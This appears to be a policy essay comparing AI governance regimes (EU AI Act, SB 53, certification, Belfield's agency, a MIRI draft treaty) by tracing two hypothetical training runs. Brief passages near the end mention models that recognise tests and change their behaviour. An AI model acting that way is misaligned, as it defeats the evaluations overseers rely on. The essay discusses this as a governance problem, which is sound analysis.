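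The G20 summit in Miami is due later in December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists its obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A coalition could act without the two leading AI powers. Its members could recognise one another's tests, share incident reports and pass similar laws. But they could not verify Chinese or American training runs, a worse version of the problem that an agency made up of American allies would have.

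## The arrangements compared: two training runs and one state's double obligations

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set rules that developers must follow, and so would the three detailed proposals: jurisdictional certification, Haydn Belfield's agency and the MIRI draft. The September call and the Manchester Compact do not yet do so. The differences between these arrangements are easiest to see by following two imaginary training runs by the same company.

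### Two runs through five arrangements

Run A takes 5 × 10²³ operations on 2,000 H100-equivalents, and run B takes 2 × 10²⁶ on 100,000. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so run A uses about a fortieth as many and run B about ten times as many. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for run A would cost about $62 million and those for run B about $3.1 billion.

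One H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the company achieves 40 per cent of that speed, each chip does about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

Run A: 5 × 10²³ ÷ (2,000 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴) = 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 7 days

Run B: 2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴) = 5.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

Run B would exceed the MIRI draft's limit for banned training after seven hours, the EU's threshold on the third day and California's on the 30th day, halfway through the run. Run A would exceed none of these, though it would need international approval under the MIRI draft.

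| Arrangement and run | Who is told | Who approves | Who inspects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, A | The public, through a summary of the training content | Nobody | AI Office, if it has doubts | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, B | European Commission, within two weeks of the company knowing it will pass the threshold | Nobody | AI Office, if it has doubts | European Commission |
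| SB 53, A | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| SB 53, B | The public at release; a state office about internal risks and incidents | Nobody | Nobody routinely | California's attorney general |
| Certification, A | National regulator, about the data centre | National regulator, for the data centre only | National regulator | National regulator |
| Certification, B | National regulator, before training | National regulator | National regulator, which the certifier assesses | National regulator; certified states can cut off trade |
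| Belfield's agency, A | Government, through test results | Nobody at first; later the national regulator, before release | National testers | National regulator |
| Belfield's agency, B | National regulator, before training | Nobody at first; later the national regulator | National auditors, later the agency's too | National regulator; exporters can withhold chips |
| MIRI draft, A | International technical body, through the state | American and Chinese inspectors | The same inspectors and the technical body | The state |
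| MIRI draft, B | Technical body, if the state discovers the run | Nobody, unless an exception applies | Technical body and other states | The state; other states as a last resort |

The arrangements differ most over run A. In California, the company could complete it without telling anyone. To sell the model in the EU, it would have to publish a summary of the training content. A company based outside the EU would also need a representative there to keep the documents and deal with regulators, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Under the MIRI draft, a single US or Chinese inspector could stop the run before it began.

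Certification affects run A indirectly. The model is too small to need a licence, but a data centre with 2,000 chips does need one, and a licensed data centre is not allowed to rent chips to an unlicensed firm. The company might therefore first hear of the rules from its cloud provider. Belfield's scheme would not require advance notice of run A, but someone would still test the finished model before release.

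For run B, the main difference is timing. The Commission could learn of the run before training starts, but California might not learn of it until the company released the model, after the 58 days in which anyone could have stopped the training. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists what the company would have to publish at release, including the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessment results.

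Both laws rely on the developer's own count of operations, so a developer could try to escape SB 53 by reporting no more than half of run B's operations. The cloud provider's bill would be the easiest way to catch this. Run A uses about 350,000 chip-hours and run B about 140 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud providers to count these hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The method fails if the developer owns its chips or divides the run among several providers.

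### What a state owes at home and abroad

A state that joins an international regime has to control its companies and convince other governments that it is doing so. The table lists the duties that nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the EU AI Act and the three AI proposals place on states. It omits SB 53 because that law creates no duties between states.

| Duty | At home | Abroad | Which cases impose it |
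|---|---|---|---|
| Legislate | Turn the agreement into duties for companies | Report the laws or submit them for assessment | Chemical, certification, Belfield, MIRI; partly nuclear and EU |
| License | Approve training runs, firms or data centres | Show that licensing meets the common standard | Certification; Belfield at a later stage |
| Keep records | Make operators account for materials or chips | Let outsiders check the accounts | Nuclear, chemical, Belfield, MIRI; partly certification |
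| Declare | Collect figures from companies and public bodies | Send them to the international body on time | Nuclear, chemical, MIRI |
| Admit inspectors | Secure entry to private sites | Accept visits, some at short notice | Nuclear, chemical, MIRI; Belfield in the last phase; EU for some AI systems |
| Protect secrets | Guard what companies hand over | Pass on only what the other side needs | Certification; MIRI for whistleblowers' identities; nuclear and EU rules mainly bind the inspectorate |
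| Control exports | License sales of sensitive goods | Refuse sales to outsiders or violators | Nuclear, chemical, certification, Belfield, MIRI |
| Correct breaches | Stop and punish the offender | Answer questions and repair the failure | All six |
| Pay | Fund the national authority | Contribute to the common budget | Nuclear, chemical, EU; MIRI for council members |

A state with obligations at both levels doesn't always have to do the work twice. A plant that weighs its plutonium for the national authority has already produced the figures the IAEA will check, and a chip register could serve both levels in the same way. But international rules can require more detail than a national regulator would. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. The draft also limits the burden by capping the challenge inspections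 a state must accept at 20 a year, though the council can change that number.

Export controls have a gap because Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, could hardly sign a treaty when few governments recognise it as a state. The MIRI researchers point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and the IAEA inspects its plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar arrangement could work for chip factories if China accepted it.

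### Stricter rules at home, refusals from abroad

Suppose a state licenses every run above 10²³ operations, while the treaty it has joined requires a licence only above 10²⁴. Run A would need permission in that state but not in a neighbouring member state that applies only the treaty's threshold. The stricter national rule is lawful if the treaty sets a minimum, as international aviation rules do. Trager and colleagues note that many governments add their own requirements to ICAO's standards. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt after a charter flight from the resort crashed. Even the MIRI draft leaves room for stricter national law. It exempts runs below 10²² operations from the technical body's oversight, but that exemption does not stop a national regulator from examining them.

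A minimum standard still has drawbacks. The company could take run A to a laxer country, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven. A government could also use extra tests to keep out foreign competitors, and developers might have to repeat expensive work to satisfy several regulators. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, addresses the last two problems by forbidding countries to duplicate each other's tests.

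An AI treaty could combine the two approaches. Any member could set a lower limit on training than the treaty's, but it would have to accept test results that another member produced by the agreed method. Allies could probably accept each other's results, but the United States and China would have trouble doing so. Trager and colleagues' suggestion of a global minimum, with stricter common standards among aligned states, is therefore more realistic.

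The opposite conflict arises when the national regulator approves a run and the international body rejects it. If a French regulator has licensed run A but the Chinese inspector refuses to sign, the company holds a valid licence it cannot use. Under the Vienna Convention, France cannot cite that licence to justify breaching its treaty obligations, but the company might sue for compensation in a French court.

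A statute could prevent most of this by making every national licence conditional on international approval. That would settle the legal conflict, but the company would still have no remedy against an unexplained refusal. A treaty should at least require written reasons, a deadline and review by someone other than the two inspectors. The deadline would have to be short, because the 30 days in MIRI's web draft is four times as long as run A, and the agency can extend it.

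Certification avoids this conflict because the certifier never rules on individual runs. But if the country loses its certificate during run B because of its regulator's failings, the developer's model may be shut out of foreign markets even if the developer has obeyed every rule. A grace period for runs already under way would be fairer, but it would weaken the threat of trade restrictions on which certification depends.

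### Secrecy law against inspection

An official who gives a company's file to a foreign inspector may be breaking domestic law. California exempts the reports it receives under SB 53 from its public records law and tells agencies to consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The exemption prevents journalists from demanding the reports, but it doesn't authorise anyone to send them abroad. Implementing legislation would have to permit disclosure to the treaty body and punish leaks. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches would still apply.

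The training data for run A might include medical records, bank details or classified documents. The MIRI draft would let the technical body's staff read such data under supervision, with a log of who had seen it, and would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices. This protects the company reasonably well, but because the evidence stays on site, it will not convince a government whose own inspectors were not there.

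The draft has a more serious problem with finished models. Under one article, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The body may demand a copy of the model from run A, so a French developer could reasonably ask whether that copy counts as information. The treaty would need to state which article prevails.

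IAEA practice offers a partial solution. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear sites, the agency began to use intelligence from member states and tightened its own security. Staff signed confidentiality agreements, only a few of them could see the material, and states could brief the director general in private. Trager and colleagues cite research that found these measures led governments to share more intelligence. But a model is worth more to a thief than most intelligence reports, and an insider can copy it in full. It would be safer to keep the model on site and release only the agreed test result.

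### Regions with their own AI laws

A treaty normally binds a federation throughout its territory, even where regional officials hold the relevant files. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he defended California's role in shaping AI policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

The deadlines alone could cause trouble. The MIRI draft gives a state five days to answer another state's concerns, while SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report an incident. The US government could therefore have to explain an incident to China ten days before the developer had to report it to California.

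Congress could solve this by passing a federal reporting law that overrides the states' laws. The political risk is that a weak federal law could remove stronger state rules and put little in their place. SB 53's equivalence clause is a milder solution, but it leaves California to judge the federal standard. SB 53 also provides a modest link to international rules by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks, according to the California Legislature. Developers could add a treaty standard to those frameworks without the state amending the law, but a company could also comply by explaining that it makes little use of the standard.

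Negotiators sometimes add a federal clause, under which a federation promises only what its central government can deliver. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention has one, and the United States invoked it. In an AI treaty, such a clause would disadvantage the other parties, who would want a limit on training to apply in every US state. The United States would have little need for it, because Congress can regulate companies that sell models across state lines.

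### The government's own models

Of the five arrangements, only the MIRI draft would clearly apply to a defence ministry that carried out run B for purely military use. The others exempt such work or place their duties on companies.

The draft concedes that its lighter checks for sensitive sites could damage the agreement if members thought them unfair. Members seem likely to think so, because countries without military data centres would face the fuller inspections. Domestically, the national authority is usually a civilian office, and it can't declare the army's chips unless the law lets it demand the figures from the army.

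States could instead agree on an allowance of uninspected military chips. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a ministry would need 16 years to complete run B, so inspectors could rule it out without entering the building. But the same chips could finish run A in about 15 days and reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ limit in 29. The allowance would therefore suit a treaty aimed only at the very largest runs. It would also depend on an accurate chip count, so it would fail if a government hid a second site.

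### A state without a regulator

A small country with cheap electricity could host run A but have no official able to examine the model. It could ask the certifying organisation for the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose. They expect certification to be cheaper for countries that request this service.

It might be cheaper for a bad reason, which is that the organisation would be assessing its own monitoring and a negative finding would embarrass its staff. Trager and colleagues separate the certifying and monitoring branches, but both would answer to the same governing body. Outside reviewers should therefore assess the countries that use the service.

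Training local officials would create less dependence. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan's air safety oversight in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined its staff to train people there. Skilled AI evaluators are harder to lend than aviation experts, because leading companies compete for them. Neighbouring countries could also share a regulator, as Euratom's members share inspectors, provided each gave it legal powers on its own territory.

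### Which tasks belong at which level

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task should stay at the lowest level able to do it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, distinguishes two reasons for it: a lower level may be effective enough, and people have an interest in governing themselves, even if a distant body would do the job slightly better. For an international agreement, it matters just as much whether another government would have reason to believe the result.

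Stopping a dangerous run easily passes the test as a national task. The national regulator knows the company, can call on the police and can act the same day. An international body would have to ask the national government to enforce its order. But the regulator needs a power to stop runs under national law, and United States law does not provide one.

Thresholds are different, because a lax threshold in one country exposes all the others, so governments should set the minimum together. A national regulator can still handle some cases alone. Trager and colleagues suggest that if one company discovers a much more efficient training method and nobody abroad knows it yet, the home regulator's knowledge may be enough for effective oversight. The regulator could tighten its own rules without revealing the method.

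Counting chips requires work at both the national and international levels. National officials can find and list chips better than foreigners can, but a rival state will not accept their totals unchecked. Where models should be tested depends on the country. Britain can test them at home, while a state without a testing institute would need to use one elsewhere.

The case for moving the approval of run A to the international level is weak. A competent national regulator can judge a model a fortieth the size of GPT-4, and several regulators can try different methods and learn from one another. Rost finds a similar arrangement adequate in American courts, where each state decides whether judges may use software that predicts reoffending. However, no body monitors the software across states, and there is no standard way to report its errors. National AI regulators could share incident reports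 while still making their own decisions.

Run B is harder to assign to either the national or the international level. A national regulator may be able to assess it, but a mistake could harm people in every country, and the government may badly want its own company to succeed.

### The case for central control, and the reply

One argument for moving such decisions to the international level is based on the models' abilities. Rost's central point is that an overseer must be able to evaluate independently what it oversees, and that this gets harder as AI systems become more capable than the people checking them. Some models already recognise tests and change their behaviour. Few countries have the experts to deal with this, so gathering them in one institution might seem sensible.

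According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computing power behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, the largest runs would be 64 times bigger after three years, and a treaty could easily take that long to pass through dozens of parliaments. Under the MIRI draft, the technical head could lower a limit within a day.

The capability argument is weaker than it seems. A model that recognises a test run by a national agency will probably recognise the same test run by a central one, and a central agency would hire from the same small pool of experts. It would also be a single point of failure, and Rost treats resistance to that as a separate requirement of good governance. Rost's evidence is tentative. It comes from one researcher's ratings of six arrangements, and the paper says it cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of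 weaker institutions.

Speed depends largely on the task. A central body can change a number quickly if its members have agreed to let it, but winning that trust may take years. Belfield notes that the IAEA was thirteen years old before states agreed on its model for full safeguards. Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to respond faster when a company breaks the rules.

The best argument for central control is that one lax national regulator can sharply raise the overall risk. Suppose ten countries each consider one dangerous run a year. Nine regulators each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving the run before them, and the tenth has a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one dangerous run goes ahead is then about 27 per cent a year. If a central body with a 1 per cent error rate made all ten decisions, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent. If every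 run needed both national and central approval, and the errors were independent, it would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

These invented figures support requiring two approvals for the few runs whose failure nobody could repair, despite the conflicts between levels. The case is much weaker for run A, where a mistake would probably do limited harm and a second approval would mostly cause delay. The 0.3 per cent also depends on the two bodies making different mistakes. If both relied on the same test and the model could recognise it, the second approval would add almost nothing.
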